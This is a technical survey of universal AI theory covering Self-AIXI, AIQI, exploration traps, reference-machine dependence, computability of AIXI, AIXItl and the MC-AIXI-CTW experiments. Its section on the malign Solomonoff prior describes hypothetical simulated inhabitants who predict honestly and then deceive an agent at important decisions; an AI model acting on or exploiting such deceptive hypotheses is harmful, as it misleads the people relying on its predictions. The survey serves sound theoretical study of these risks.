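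In the earlier example with two cycles left, Left pays 0.5, and Right either always pays 1, with probability 0.4, or never pays. AIXI values Right at 1.1 and Left at 1.0, because it knows it will use what Right reveals to choose the better button in the second cycle. If Self-AIXI expects to press either button with equal probability in the second cycle, it values Right at 0.85 and Left at 0.95, so it presses Left. An agent sees exploring as worthwhile only if it expects to use the result sensibly. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that the framework also describes human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will follow.

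Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's value converges to AIXI's. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) adds that the agent must still explore enough to gather the right data. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, like Wyeth, call the assumptions behind the original proof unjustified. They make the agent take a random action with a small fixed probability in each cycle, and prove that its gap then ends up below a small number ε that depends on this probability.

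### AIQI: predicting reward directly

Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), has no model of the environment at all. Most practical reinforcement learning is also model-free, but every earlier agent proved optimal in general environments used a model. AIQI has been proved asymptotically ε-optimal in such environments.

AIQI uses a Bayesian mixture of hypotheses to predict its *return* from the history and the next action. The return is the discounted reward it collects over the next H cycles, rounded down to a multiple of 1/M. In each cycle, AIQI takes the action with the highest expected return under this mixture, except that with a small probability τ it takes a random action instead.

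The agent knows the return of an action only after H cycles, so it cannot record the return of its latest action before it chooses the next one. AIQI therefore writes returns into its history only at every Nth cycle, with N at least as large as H, so that each return it needs is already complete. It uses N predictors in turn, one for each way of placing the entries N cycles apart.

Kim and Lee give settings that guarantee a final gap of at most ε. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the following are enough:

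| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Cycles in each return, H | 149 |
| Rounding of returns, 1/M | 1/2,000 |
| Number of predictors, N | 226 |
| Probability of a random action, τ | 1/2,000 |

The proof again uses Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, this time to show that the predicted returns merge with the true ones. Because the agent sometimes acts at random, every short sequence of actions has some positive probability, so the predictions must become accurate for all of them, including those the agent doesn't normally choose. AIQI's choice in each cycle is then nearly the best one, given how it will act later.

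That alone would not be enough, since an agent could choose the best action given its own bad habits and still do worse than it would without them. Kim and Lee show that the total gap is at most γ^L plus the discounted shortfalls of single choices over the next L cycles. The shortfalls are averaged over what would happen if the agent switched to better actions. With the settings above, L is 78, γ^L is about 0.02, and the shortfalls add at most another 0.08.

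AIQI also eventually becomes nearly optimal under the mixture ξ, the standard that defines AIXI. Its exploration doesn't prevent this, because the comparison starts from late histories and so leaves out the reward lost to early exploration.

AIQI, however, never stops taking some random actions, so its gap from optimal performance need not go to zero. Its guarantee covers only discounts that fall geometrically or faster, which excludes a horizon that grows with the agent's age.

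AIQI also needs a *grain of truth* about itself, meaning that its hypotheses must include the true relation between its actions and its returns. But this relation depends on AIQI's policy, which depends on the hypotheses. Self-AIXI's mixture over policies raises the same problem. One solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including ones that can consult it, and randomises when any definite answer would contradict itself.

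Finally, AIQI is not self-optimising, because it cannot always learn from another player's history. Kim and Lee describe a task that comes in rounds. At the end of each round, the agent gets 1 if it took action 1 in every cycle, 0 if it began with action 1 and then deviated, and, for instance, 0.3 if it began with any other action. Suppose AIQI watches a player who completes the series in only 15% of the rounds that begin with action 1. AIQI learns that beginning with action 1 brings 0.15 on average and any other beginning brings 0.3, so it avoids action 1. A planner that knows the rules would take action 1 throughout and get 1. AIXI can use such records because it learns about the environment separately from the player's habits.

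### When exploring everything is ruinous

All these agents pass a test that AIXI fails, but an agent can also pass it by falling into a trap from which it cannot escape. In the trap example, an agent that presses Right and AIXI, which does not, compare as follows:

| | Reward per cycle if Right is safe | Gap if Right is safe | Reward per cycle if Right is a trap | Gap if Right is a trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
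| AIXI | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Agent that tries Right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent that tries Right has no gap in either environment, so it is asymptotically optimal, while AIXI is not. But with a weight of 0.6 on the trap, AIXI's expected reward is 0.5, higher than the other agent's 0.4.

The danger is more general than this example. Aslanides warns that in an uncertain environment with traps, an agent can be asymptotically optimal only if it explores so boldly that it eventually falls into them. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), by the three researchers who designed Inq, proves that asymptotically optimal agents must try everything infinitely often, so every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. Since one such event is the agent's own destruction, the agent eventually either destroys itself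 or loses the ability to do so. For an agent acting in the wider world, losing that ability would usually mean that something had severely restricted it.

The theorem for strongly optimal agents assumes that the environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that recognised such an environment could safely stop exploring. The conclusion holds without this assumption for the asymptotically optimal agents that existed when the paper appeared.

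A stricter test uses *regret*, the difference between the total undiscounted reward of the best policy and that of the agent. Ideally, regret grows more slowly than the number of cycles, so that the average loss per cycle goes to zero. But no policy can achieve this in all environments. Suppose one of two actions leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. If it first chooses the wrong action, its regret is m after m cycles, and every deterministic policy chooses wrongly in one of the two possible environments. Asymptotic optimality, by contrast, is too lenient a test here, since every policy satisfies it after the first cycle.

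The two tests are linked when mistakes are reversible. Leike calls an environment recoverable if, as time passes, an agent that has behaved as badly as possible can switch to the optimal policy and lose almost nothing compared with having followed it from the start. In such an environment, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean also has slowly growing regret if its discount weights fall steadily without reaching zero and its horizon grows more slowly than its age. Asymptotic optimality is therefore a reasonable requirement in these environments, and AIXI's failure to meet it is a defect.

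When mistakes can be irreversible, AIXI's caution may be the better policy, but only if its weights are reasonable. It presses Right at once if it gives the trap a weight of 0.4. At a weight of 0.6 it never presses Right, and no percept it receives will correct that weight.

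## How far the choice depends on the reference machine

Whether AIXI tries an untested action depends on weights that come from program lengths, and those lengths depend on the reference machine. A poor choice of machine does limited harm to a predictor, but it can lead an agent to follow almost any policy.

### What a change of machine costs a predictor

The *invariance theorem* says that for any two universal machines U and U′ there is a constant c such that

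|K_U(ν) − K_U′(ν)| ≤ c, for every environment ν.

Two reference machines can run each other's programs through interpreters, as Python can run Lisp programs through a Lisp interpreter written in Python. The length K of the shortest program that prints a sequence therefore differs between the machines by at most c, the length of the longer interpreter. Solomonoff's predictor makes at most K errors on a deterministic sequence, so changing the machine adds at most c errors to this limit. For example, if a 1,000-bit program prints the digits of π on one machine and the interpreter takes 200 bits, the predictor makes at most 1,200 errors on those digits when it uses the other machine.

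The effect on the weights is much larger, because K appears there as an exponent. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calculates that a hypothesis's weight, rescaled to make all weights sum to one, can change by a factor of up to 4^c, or about 10^120 for c = 200.

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, gives an extreme case. The result s of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no short program on a natural machine, so its probability there is around 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints s when its input is 0, and when its input begins with 1, it passes the rest to the natural machine. This second machine is universal and makes every other program only one bit longer, but it gives s a probability of more than 1/2.

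A predictor that uses this machine at first predicts s. If the data differ from s, that one program drops out, and the predictor continues with the natural machine's programs at their usual relative weights. The absurd starting weight causes about one error.

As Neth explains in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), the predictions of any two universal priors almost surely merge as data accumulate. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in algorithmic information theory therefore tend to treat the choice of machine as unimportant, and they prove only theorems that hold for all universal machines.

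### The dogmatic prior

AIXI observes only the results of the actions it takes, and Leike and Hutter use this to prove that no invariance theorem holds for its behaviour. Their main example is the *dogmatic prior*, which makes AIXI follow a policy chosen in advance.

Take any computable policy π, such as "always press Left", and the ordinary mixture ξ on a good machine. Define an environment ν that gives every percept the same probability as ξ for as long as the agent follows π. Once the agent takes any other action, ν gives a reward of 0 in that cycle and forever after. A program can approximate ν from below, because it can do so for ξ and can compute π, so ν is one of AIXI's hypotheses. The new mixture is

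ξ′ = ½ × ν + (ε/2) × ξ, for some small number ε.

This is still a universal mixture, because every environment in ξ keeps a positive weight.

With ε = 0.01, ν makes up 1/1.01, or about 0.99, of the new mixture, and ξ makes up the remaining 0.0099. These shares stay the same while the agent follows π, because ν and ξ then give every percept the same probability. Departing from π is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its value under the mixture is at most 0.0099. Following π is worth as much as it is under ξ alone, so AIXI follows π after every history in which ξ gives that policy a value above 0.01.

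Suppose Left always gives a reward of 0.5 and Right always gives a reward of 1. If π is "always press Left", AIXI never learns what reward Right gives, as in the trap example.

Leike and Hutter also consider a task in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If π gets only every third bit right, AIXI still follows π and does worse than an agent that guesses at random. AIXI abandons π only if it comes to expect almost no reward from it, since deviating then risks little reward.

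The dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run the good machine's programs, because 2^(−7) is slightly less than 0.01. Switching to this machine would raise the limit on a predictor's errors by only 7, but it can make AIXI press Left forever.

With a smaller ε, the agent keeps following π under even worse conditions. Since rewards far in the future hardly count, Leike and Hutter can choose ε to make AIXI's value as close as they like to π's in every environment, including uncomputable ones. If the agent has a finite lifetime, then for every policy, computable or not, there is a reference machine on which AIXI follows it.

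### Why the bound on unlikely hypotheses does not help

Hypotheses with a combined weight of δ cannot change AIXI's choice if the margin of that choice is greater than δ. This is consistent with the dogmatic prior, in which one strange hypothesis, ν, determines everything the agent does. The bound only limits the effect of hypotheses with little weight, and ν has a weight of 0.99.

On the dogmatic machine, the ordinary hypotheses are the ones with little weight, and setting them aside means setting δ to 0.0099. If following π is worth V under ξ, then ν contributes 0.99 × V to the value of following π and nothing to the value of departing from it. The ordinary hypotheses, which would correct the agent's dogma, cannot reverse this ranking if 0.99 × V > 0.0099, or equivalently V > 0.01. The bound thus gives exactly Leike and Hutter's condition.

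On the good machine, a program for ν has to describe ξ, the policy π and the rule about departures. If this takes 300 bits, ν has prior weight 2^(−300), so it can affect only choices that are almost exactly tied. The bound holds on both machines, but it allows an observer to ignore different hypotheses on each.

### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter's other example is the machine on which all actions tie, built for an agent with a finite lifetime of m cycles. When there are two actions, 0 and 1, the first m bits of every program are switches, one for each cycle. If a cycle's switch is 1, the machine flips the agent's action before passing it to the rest of the program.

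Every program with a given switch set to 0 has an equally long counterpart with that switch set to 1. Suppose the rest of the program gives a reward of 1 for Right and 0 for Left. With the switch, half of its weight rewards Right and half rewards Left, so both buttons have an expected reward of 0.5. The agent can tell from the reward how the switch was set in this cycle, but it can't use this later because each cycle has its own switch. Every policy therefore has the same value.

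This machine is more contrived than the dogmatic one. For a lifetime of 1,000 cycles, all its programs must be longer than 1,000 bits, and the construction stops working if the designer lengthens the agent's life without changing the machine. A predictor would have a similar problem on such a machine, because a limit of more than 1,000 errors allows all of the first 1,000 predictions to be wrong.

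### What becomes of AIXI's optimality

Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Pareto optimality was one of two standards that had seemed to show that AIXI is optimal whatever the true environment is, and Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI meets it.

Suppose that some policy does better than "always press Left" in one environment. The two policies must take different actions after some history. Some computable environment reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent presses Left next, and 0 forever if it does anything else. "Always press Left" does better there, so the other policy is not at least as good in every environment. The same argument works for any policy, even an uncomputable one, because the environment only has to store one history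 and one action.

The other standard is *Legg-Hutter intelligence*, which Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 as a measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A policy's score is its average value over all environments, weighted by the universal prior:

Υ(π) = Σ w_ν × V(π, ν), over all environments ν.

A policy's score is its value under the mixture ξ before the first action. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, provided that the agent and the measure use the same reference machine.

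Leike and Hutter show what can happen when AIXI and the measure used to score it have different reference machines. Suppose AIXI's first action is Left, and the measure gives 99% of its weight to an environment where starting with Left leads to a reward of 0 forever and starting with any other action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any policy that starts with Right scores at least 0.99.

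Changing the agent's machine while keeping the measure fixed can make AIXI score almost as low as possible. Some computable policy scores that low, because a program can store the first actions of the worst policy, and later actions hardly affect the score. A dogmatic prior for that policy makes AIXI score almost as low. Conversely, for any computable policy, including "do nothing", some choice of the measure's machine gives it a score close to the maximum.

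Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues treat universal AI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. If the Legg-Hutter score orders this continuum, we must choose a reference machine before we can tell which agents are further along it.

### Worlds whose inhabitants try to steer the prior

Leike and Hutter designed the dogmatic machine to make AIXI choose badly, but Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that even an ordinary reference machine may give considerable weight to harmful hypotheses. Mark Xu sets out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

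Since the universal prior ignores running time, a short program can simulate a universe long enough for intelligent life to evolve. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules. He guesses that about 16 bytes could specify the rules, a starting pattern that eventually leads to intelligent life, and a way of reading output from one cell. For such universes in general, he gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

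The inhabitants might work out that their universe has a short program, and that anyone who uses the universal prior will therefore give it some weight. If they want to influence that person's world, they can simulate it and make the output cell show exactly what the person observes. Their universe then counts as a successful hypothesis and keeps its weight. When the person faces an important decision, the inhabitants change the output to the prediction that suits them.

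The limit on the number of errors gives little protection, because one error at the right moment may be enough to cause harm. The danger is even greater for an agent because, as a commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) points out, predictors with goals of their own could make false predictions about actions the agent is unlikely to take. No percept would then refute those predictions.

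These programs have to compete with honest ones, which simulate our universe and print what the person observes. An honest program must specify where in the universe to find those observations, which may take many bits. The inhabitants can find the place by reasoning, so their program does not have to contain it. They can also concentrate on cases that matter to them. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a prior that favours the inhabitants' world, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring the other cases would increase their influence by a factor of 10^9 to 10^12, equivalent to shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits.

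One objection is that a program that predicts honestly and then deceives must be longer than one that is always honest. Xu replies that the program needs no instruction to deceive, because the deception follows from the inhabitants' own plans. Another objection is that different civilisations want different things, so their efforts cancel out. But a program's weight falls exponentially with its length, so a single simple universe may have most of the influence. A hundred equally influential civilisations could also avoid most of the conflict by each acting with a probability of 1%.

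The inhabitants may also be unable to control the output, because the simplest rules for reading a universe start at its beginning, long before anyone lives there. Christiano answers that programs whose output no one manipulates have the same difficulty, since they too must start reading at a particular late time.

A critic takes this objection further in *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, arguing that the inhabitants can observe their physics but not the rule that turns it into output. If 80 instructions could each write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing, there would be 3^80 possible rules, or about 10^38, and no amount of intelligence would help the inhabitants guess the correct one. Christiano answers that they can ignore the rules they cannot influence and try to influence many of the others at once, for instance by arranging matter in enormous patterns or producing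 collisions of unprecedented energy. A rule that reads such a signal may well be shorter than one that reads a particular camera on Earth.

The inhabitants also have to predict how someone else will use the prior. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that this works only if controlling the prior takes less computing power than using it. A commenter replies that such gaps are common because algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency.

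Cole Wyeth had been sceptical of the whole argument but partly changed his mind in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. He reduces the question to comparing the length of the laws of the inhabitants' universe with the length of the description that picks out the observer in ours. The universal prior is not restricted to the observations of thinking beings, so a program that models our universe directly needs extra bits to rule out places such as the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. The inhabitants would simulate only decision-makers, so a program that runs their universe does not need those bits.

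Wyeth still sees many obstacles. Life has to evolve fairly early in a simple universe, and its inhabitants must be strongly interested in other worlds and have a lot of spare computing power. The hypothesis must also specify when they intervene. Moments with short descriptions become rarer over time, so an agent that keeps seeing no intervention gradually learns that it is not in such a simulation. He guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

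Nobody has measured either of Wyeth's two lengths, and an error of 40 bits would change the odds by a factor of a trillion. Christiano's argument therefore shows only that such hypotheses might dominate. If they do, the bound on low-weight hypotheses does not help, because these programs are short. A better reference machine might not help either. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* claims that Solomonoff induction is not essential to the argument, which it replaces with a more general one.

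### The search for a natural machine

Most people would agree that the dogmatic machine is unnatural, but it is hard to say why in mathematical terms. In Müller's example, the machine that prints s needs one extra bit to imitate the natural machine, while the natural machine needs about a million to imitate it. He therefore proposed that unnatural machines are those that are hard for other machines to imitate.

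To turn this into a probability for each machine, he imagined a random walk. The walk starts at any universal machine, which receives a random bit as the beginning of its input. From then on, it behaves like some machine that receives only the rest of the input. If that second machine is universal, the walk moves to it and repeats the step. The walk should reach natural machines often and unnatural ones rarely. If the walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, these would be the machines' probabilities, regardless of where it started.

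Müller proved that no such frequencies exist for the set of all machines. He constructed an endless chain of machines in which each imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1 along the chain. If those probabilities were 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on, a walk that entered the chain at its start would have a 58% chance of never leaving it. He compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly imitates slightly altered copies of itself.

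Some restricted sets of machines do have stable frequencies, but somebody has to choose the set. Müller argues that every other attempt will run into a similar problem. If a program can relabel the outputs of an acceptable set of machines, so that each machine prints a different string in place of the original, the new set is just as acceptable but gives the strings different probabilities. Mathematics alone cannot determine which string should stand for which object.

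Averaging over all universal machines does not avoid the choice of reference machine, because the designer then has to choose weights for the machines. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* proves that a weighted average of universal mixtures is itself a universal mixture, so it is the prior of some single machine.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests choosing the reference machine by convention. Everyone would agree on a minimal machine as a "Schelling point", an option that people can converge on because it stands out. They would supply their background knowledge and preferred programming languages separately, making any bias from them explicit. This would keep the constants in theorems about prediction small. A small constant limits a predictor's errors, but it does not guarantee that an agent using the machine acts well.

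### Short interpreters and a learning phase

Hutter suggested in his 2005 book that a reference machine should have a short interpreter on some standard machine. Leike and Hutter also consider the reverse requirement, that the standard machine should have a short interpreter on the chosen one. They give upper limits for their two bad machines. Here U is the good machine, and K(U) is the length of its shortest program for imitating itself:

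| Bad machine | Extra bits to run U's programs on it | Extra bits to run its programs on U |
|---|---|---|
| Dogmatic, with ε = 0.01 | 7 | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant |
| Indifferent, with lifetime m | m | K(U) + K(m) + a constant |

The indifferent machine fails the reverse requirement if the agent has a long life, but the dogmatic machine easily meets it. If π is a simple policy such as "always press Left", the dogmatic machine's interpreter on U may also be short.

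Only a strict limit on the length of the interpreters between the chosen machine and the standard machine would prevent a single environment from dominating the prior. Suppose again that the environment ν, which ends all reward when the agent deviates from the policy π, takes 300 bits on the standard machine. If both interpreters must be under 100 bits, ν still takes more than 200 bits on the chosen machine, so its prior weight is below 2^(−200). With a limit of 400 bits, ν could have almost all the weight. Leike and Hutter object that this approach only moves the problem, because somebody still has to choose the standard machine.

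Another defence is an initial learning phase in which an operator overrides the agent's actions. Under the dogmatic prior, one forced departure from π would be enough if it led to any reward above 0. The environment ν assigns that percept probability zero, so observing it rules out ν permanently, and AIXI then acts on the ordinary mixture.

A learning phase works against the original dogmatic prior, but a small change to the environment defeats it. The environment can leave every action unpunished for the first 1,000 cycles, then end all reward the first time the agent departs from the prescribed policy. A learning phase of 1,000 cycles provides no evidence against this environment, and a reference machine can give it a weight of 0.99. On a machine not designed for this purpose, such an environment would usually need extra bits to specify when the punishment begins, so a learning phase can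 still correct many accidental biases.

An operator cannot correct an agent's beliefs about actions that are too dangerous to try. For example, an agent may give a large weight to an environment just like ours except that destroying the sun brings enormous rewards, and no operator could test that hypothesis. Agents that explore on purpose can escape a dogmatic prior without an operator, but they face the same risk from irreversible actions.

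### Whether the prior is objective

Solomonoff's theory is supposed to make Ockham's razor precise. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asks whether the theory's need for a reference machine makes complexity subjective. Neth argues that this need creates a serious problem for anyone who wants a universal prior.

Suppose a sequence begins with ten zeros. On a natural machine, the shortest program that prints zeros forever is shorter than the shortest one that prints ten zeros and then ones, so the prior gives another zero a higher probability than a one. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the second program is shorter, and a one is more probable. The name comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue", which describes things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. The word "grue" seems more complicated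 than "green" only in a language that has "green" as a basic word.

Defenders of the prior reply that the disagreement is temporary, since universal priors almost surely converge. Neth accepts this for the sake of argument, but notes that convergence gives no reason to prefer either prediction after ten zeros or any other finite number.

The reply is weaker for AIXI, because convergence covers only the consequences of actions the agent takes. If an agent follows π forever, the dogmatic mixture and the ordinary one agree about everything it observes, but they never come to agree about what would happen if it stopped following π. Two AIXI agents with different machines may also choose different actions from the start, and then they do not share a history. *Realism about the external world* follows the field's usual practice and counts as predictions of its own theory only what holds for every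 universal machine. That practice would leave almost no predictions about AIXI's actions, since with a finite lifetime every policy is AIXI's policy on some machine.

Neth's own objection is that the appeal to convergence conflicts with another common defence, that computers can approximate the universal prior even though they cannot calculate it. No computable prior covers all the computable sequences, and if two approximations rule out different sequences, their predictions need not converge.

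Two computable priors can continue to disagree however many bits are observed. For example, under one prior each bit is a fair coin toss, and under another every bit is certain to be zero. After any number of zeros, the first still assigns probability 0 to all future bits being zero, while the second assigns it probability 1.

A defender could say that an agent has the uncomputable prior and uses approximations only to report it, but Neth doubts that a physical agent can have such a prior. One could also accept only approximations that agree about which sequences are impossible, but this would rule out some computable patterns in advance, which Solomonoff's theory was meant to avoid.

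None of this is a new difficulty for subjective Bayesians, who regard every prior as expressing somebody's assumptions. Savage, for example, accepted that honest people with the same evidence might still disagree. On this view, choosing a reference machine for AIXI means making assumptions about the world, including what would happen if the agent took actions it will never try.

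## Computing the rule, and what approximations have shown

No program can calculate AIXI's actions exactly. One obstacle lies in the predictions and another in the planning.

AIXI calculates the probability of a percept by dividing the total weight of the programs that fit both the history and the percept by the total weight of the programs that fit the history. A computer can only approach each total from below, by finding more programs. Suppose it has found programs that fit the history with a total weight of 0.05, of which 0.02 belongs to programs that predict a reward. Its estimate of the probability of a reward is then 0.4. If it finds another program with a weight of 0.05 that predicts no reward, the estimate drops to 0.2. If the next program has the same weight and predicts a reward, the estimate rises to about 0.47. The estimate eventually settles, but the computer has no way to determine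 when.

Planning remains an obstacle even if the agent knows its environment. Veness, Ng and colleagues note in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) that the time needed to calculate an action directly grows exponentially with the number of cycles the agent looks ahead. Tic-tac-toe, for example, has 9 possible actions and 19,683 ways to fill the board with noughts, crosses and blanks. An agent that looked nine cycles ahead without knowing the rules would have to consider about 10^47 sequences of actions and board positions.

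### How uncomputable AIXI is

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, measure how hard AIXI is to compute using the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts problems by the help a computer would need to solve them. Computable functions are at the bottom. Limit-computable functions are above them. A program for one of these can keep revising its answer until it converges to the correct one, but there is no general way to tell when it has done so. Higher levels require a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will stop. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit-computable, because otherwise no ordinary computer could approach its behaviour and the ideal could not guide practical research.

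The value of an action in AIXI's mixture is limit-computable if the agent uses the Bellman equation, meaning that a program can produce a series of estimates that converge to it. If Left is worth 0.6 and Right 0.5, the estimate for Left will eventually stay higher, and the program will select Left from then on. But if both are worth exactly 0.5, the order may keep changing, with estimates of 0.501 for Left and 0.499 for Right followed by 0.4999 and 0.5001. No finite amount of computation can establish that the values are equal, so the program cannot determine when to apply its tie-breaking rule.

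An agent that accepts a small loss ε does not need to recognise ties. For example, it can keep its current recommendation until another action's estimate is more than 0.0005 higher. Because the estimates converge, the recommendation changes only finitely many times. With γ = 0.95, losing 0.0005 in every choice reduces total value by at most 0.01. Leike and Hutter prove that such ε-optimal versions of AIXI are limit-computable, and that ε can shrink towards zero over time.

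Their upper limits for agents with an infinite lifetime are:

| Agent | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which never stops | Limit-computable | Computable |
| AIXI, using the Bellman equation | At most one level above limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| AIXI, using the one-line formula | At most two levels above | At most one level above |

The one-line formula is harder to compute than the Bellman equation because it counts rewards only from programs that keep producing output, so looking one cycle further ahead may eliminate some programs and lower the estimate. Under the Bellman equation, if rewards are never negative, looking further ahead never lowers the estimate, so an algorithm can approximate the total from below.

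Leike and Hutter also prove that AIXI is not computable on any reference machine. If a program computed AIXI's policy, some computable environment could run that program and give a reward of 0 as long as the agent's actions matched the program's output, and 1 forever after the first mismatch. AIXI would never deviate, so its estimate of its own value would have to approach 0. But, as in the proof that AIXI stops exploring, the environment keeps at least its prior weight w, so deviating is always worth at least w and the estimate cannot approach 0.

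This proof leaves open whether a program could compute a nearly optimal policy, but Leike and Hutter show that none can on at least one reference machine. They construct a machine that gives most of the weight to an environment whose observations spell out the number of a program. One button then gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The other gives 1 forever if the numbered program halts, and otherwise the environment ends. Any policy within 1/9 of the optimal value has to press the better button, so computing one would solve the halting problem.

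BayesExp, an agent that explores on purpose, relies on optimal policies that are generally not limit-computable, but *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives a limit-computable version that is still weakly asymptotically optimal.

Limit computability is a weak guarantee for an agent, because a program that converges to the right action after an unknown time may still output the wrong one when the agent has to act. Hutter describes the convergence as extremely slow and of no direct practical use.

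### AIXItl: limits on length and time

Hutter designed a computable agent, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per cycle. He had first considered keeping AIXI's formula and averaging only over environments within these limits, but that agent would still plan by brute force. In chess, a brute-force player with a reasonable amount of time per move is very weak, so matching every such player is not worth much.

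AIXItl searches through policies instead of environments. Each candidate is a program that outputs an action in every cycle, together with an estimate of the reward it will collect from then on. The agent works as follows:

1. It generates every string up to a chosen length and keeps those that are valid proofs that some program's estimate never exceeds its true expected reward under the mixture ξ.
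2. It discards programs longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program for up to t steps. If a program does not finish, its estimate counts as 0.
4. It takes the action that comes with the highest estimate.

Without the proofs, a program that always output the maximum estimate would control the agent. These proofs are possible even though the true values are uncomputable, because the expected reward, before division by the weight of the history, can be approximated from below. A program can search for a fixed time and output the total it has found so far, which never exceeds the true total. With enough time, programs of this kind come as close as we like to AIXI's optimal value.

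Each cycle runs about 2^l programs for t steps each, so it takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. If l is 100 bits, only the length of a dozen typed characters, and t is 1,000,000, that is about 10^36 steps. A computer performing 10^18 steps per second would need about 40 billion years to choose one action. The search for proofs happens only once, before the first cycle, but takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

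Hutter proves that AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. A higher estimate does not guarantee that AIXItl collects more reward. A program may act very well even if there is no manageable proof of how much reward it will earn. AIXItl can also switch programs in every cycle, and a program may be unable to continue what another has started, just as a chess player may struggle to take over someone else's game. Because the estimates depend on ξ, a badly chosen reference machine can also make them misleading.

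Hutter uses encryption to show what AIXI leaves out by ignoring computing time. In the RSA system, anyone who can factor a large public number can decrypt the messages. The instruction "factor the number, then decrypt" is short, so AIXI needs very little experience to learn it, and the time needed for factoring doesn't count against it. AIXItl could do the same in principle, but it couldn't find the factors in any practical set-up time.

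### An agent that runs on a workstation

Veness and colleagues built the first practical approximation of AIXI, MC-AIXI-CTW. It replaces the mixture over all programs with a mixture over prediction suffix trees, and the exhaustive search with random sampling.

A prediction suffix tree predicts the next bit from the most recent bits. For instance, it may use one probability if the last bit was 1, and look one bit further back if it was 0. The agent learns each probability by counting. After a ones and b zeros in the same context, the probability that the next bit is 1 is (a + 1/2)/(a + b + 1), so three ones and no zeros give 0.875. The agent writes the whole history in bits, including its actions, but the trees predict only the percepts.

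The prior gives more weight to small trees. If a tree can use at most the last two bits, there are five possible trees. The one that uses no past bits has weight 1/2, and the other four have weight 1/8 each. The number of trees grows very quickly with the maximum depth, but a method called context tree weighting computes the exact mixture without listing them. At each node in the largest tree, it averages two predictions, one that uses no older bits and one that uses one more. Updating the mixture after each new bit takes a number of steps proportional to the maximum depth.

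The agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates possible futures by drawing percepts from the mixture, and gives more simulations to actions that have done well so far. Within each simulation, it updates the mixture on the imagined percepts, so the plan accounts for what the agent would learn. As the number of simulations grows, the estimated values converge to those of an exhaustive search over the same number of cycles.

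Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems and a version of the video game Pacman. In "Tiger", a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The reward is 10 for opening the door with the gold, −100 for opening the other, and −1 for listening, which indicates the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. After the agent listens once, opening the more promising door has an expected reward of −6.5. If it listens twice and hears the tiger behind the same door both times, the expected reward rises to about 6.7, so the agent does better by gathering information first. In "Extended Tiger", the reward for the gold is 30, but the agent starts in a chair, can hear the tiger only while sitting, and has to stand up before it opens a door.

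The agent first learned while taking many random actions, and then played 5,000 cycles without them. To see how much the tree search contributed, Veness and colleagues also tried a simpler planner, which evaluates each action by simulating random behaviour afterwards. The results for six of the problems were:

| Problem | Cycles of learning | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Reward per cycle | Reward with the simpler planner |
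|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays at random unless it has just won with rock, in which case it plays rock again. The best policy is to play scissors whenever the opponent is choosing at random. Scissors wins and loses equally often, but every loss is to rock, so the agent can win the next round with paper. The agent achieved this policy's average of 1/4 per round. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the agent came close to 1/18 per round, the most it could win against a perfect opponent.

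The agent did at least as well as two earlier general learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on all eight problems. The tree search made a large difference only in Extended Tiger, where the simpler planner did about as badly as an agent that listens forever. Veness and colleagues suggest that most of these problems depend more on learning an accurate model than on planning many steps ahead.

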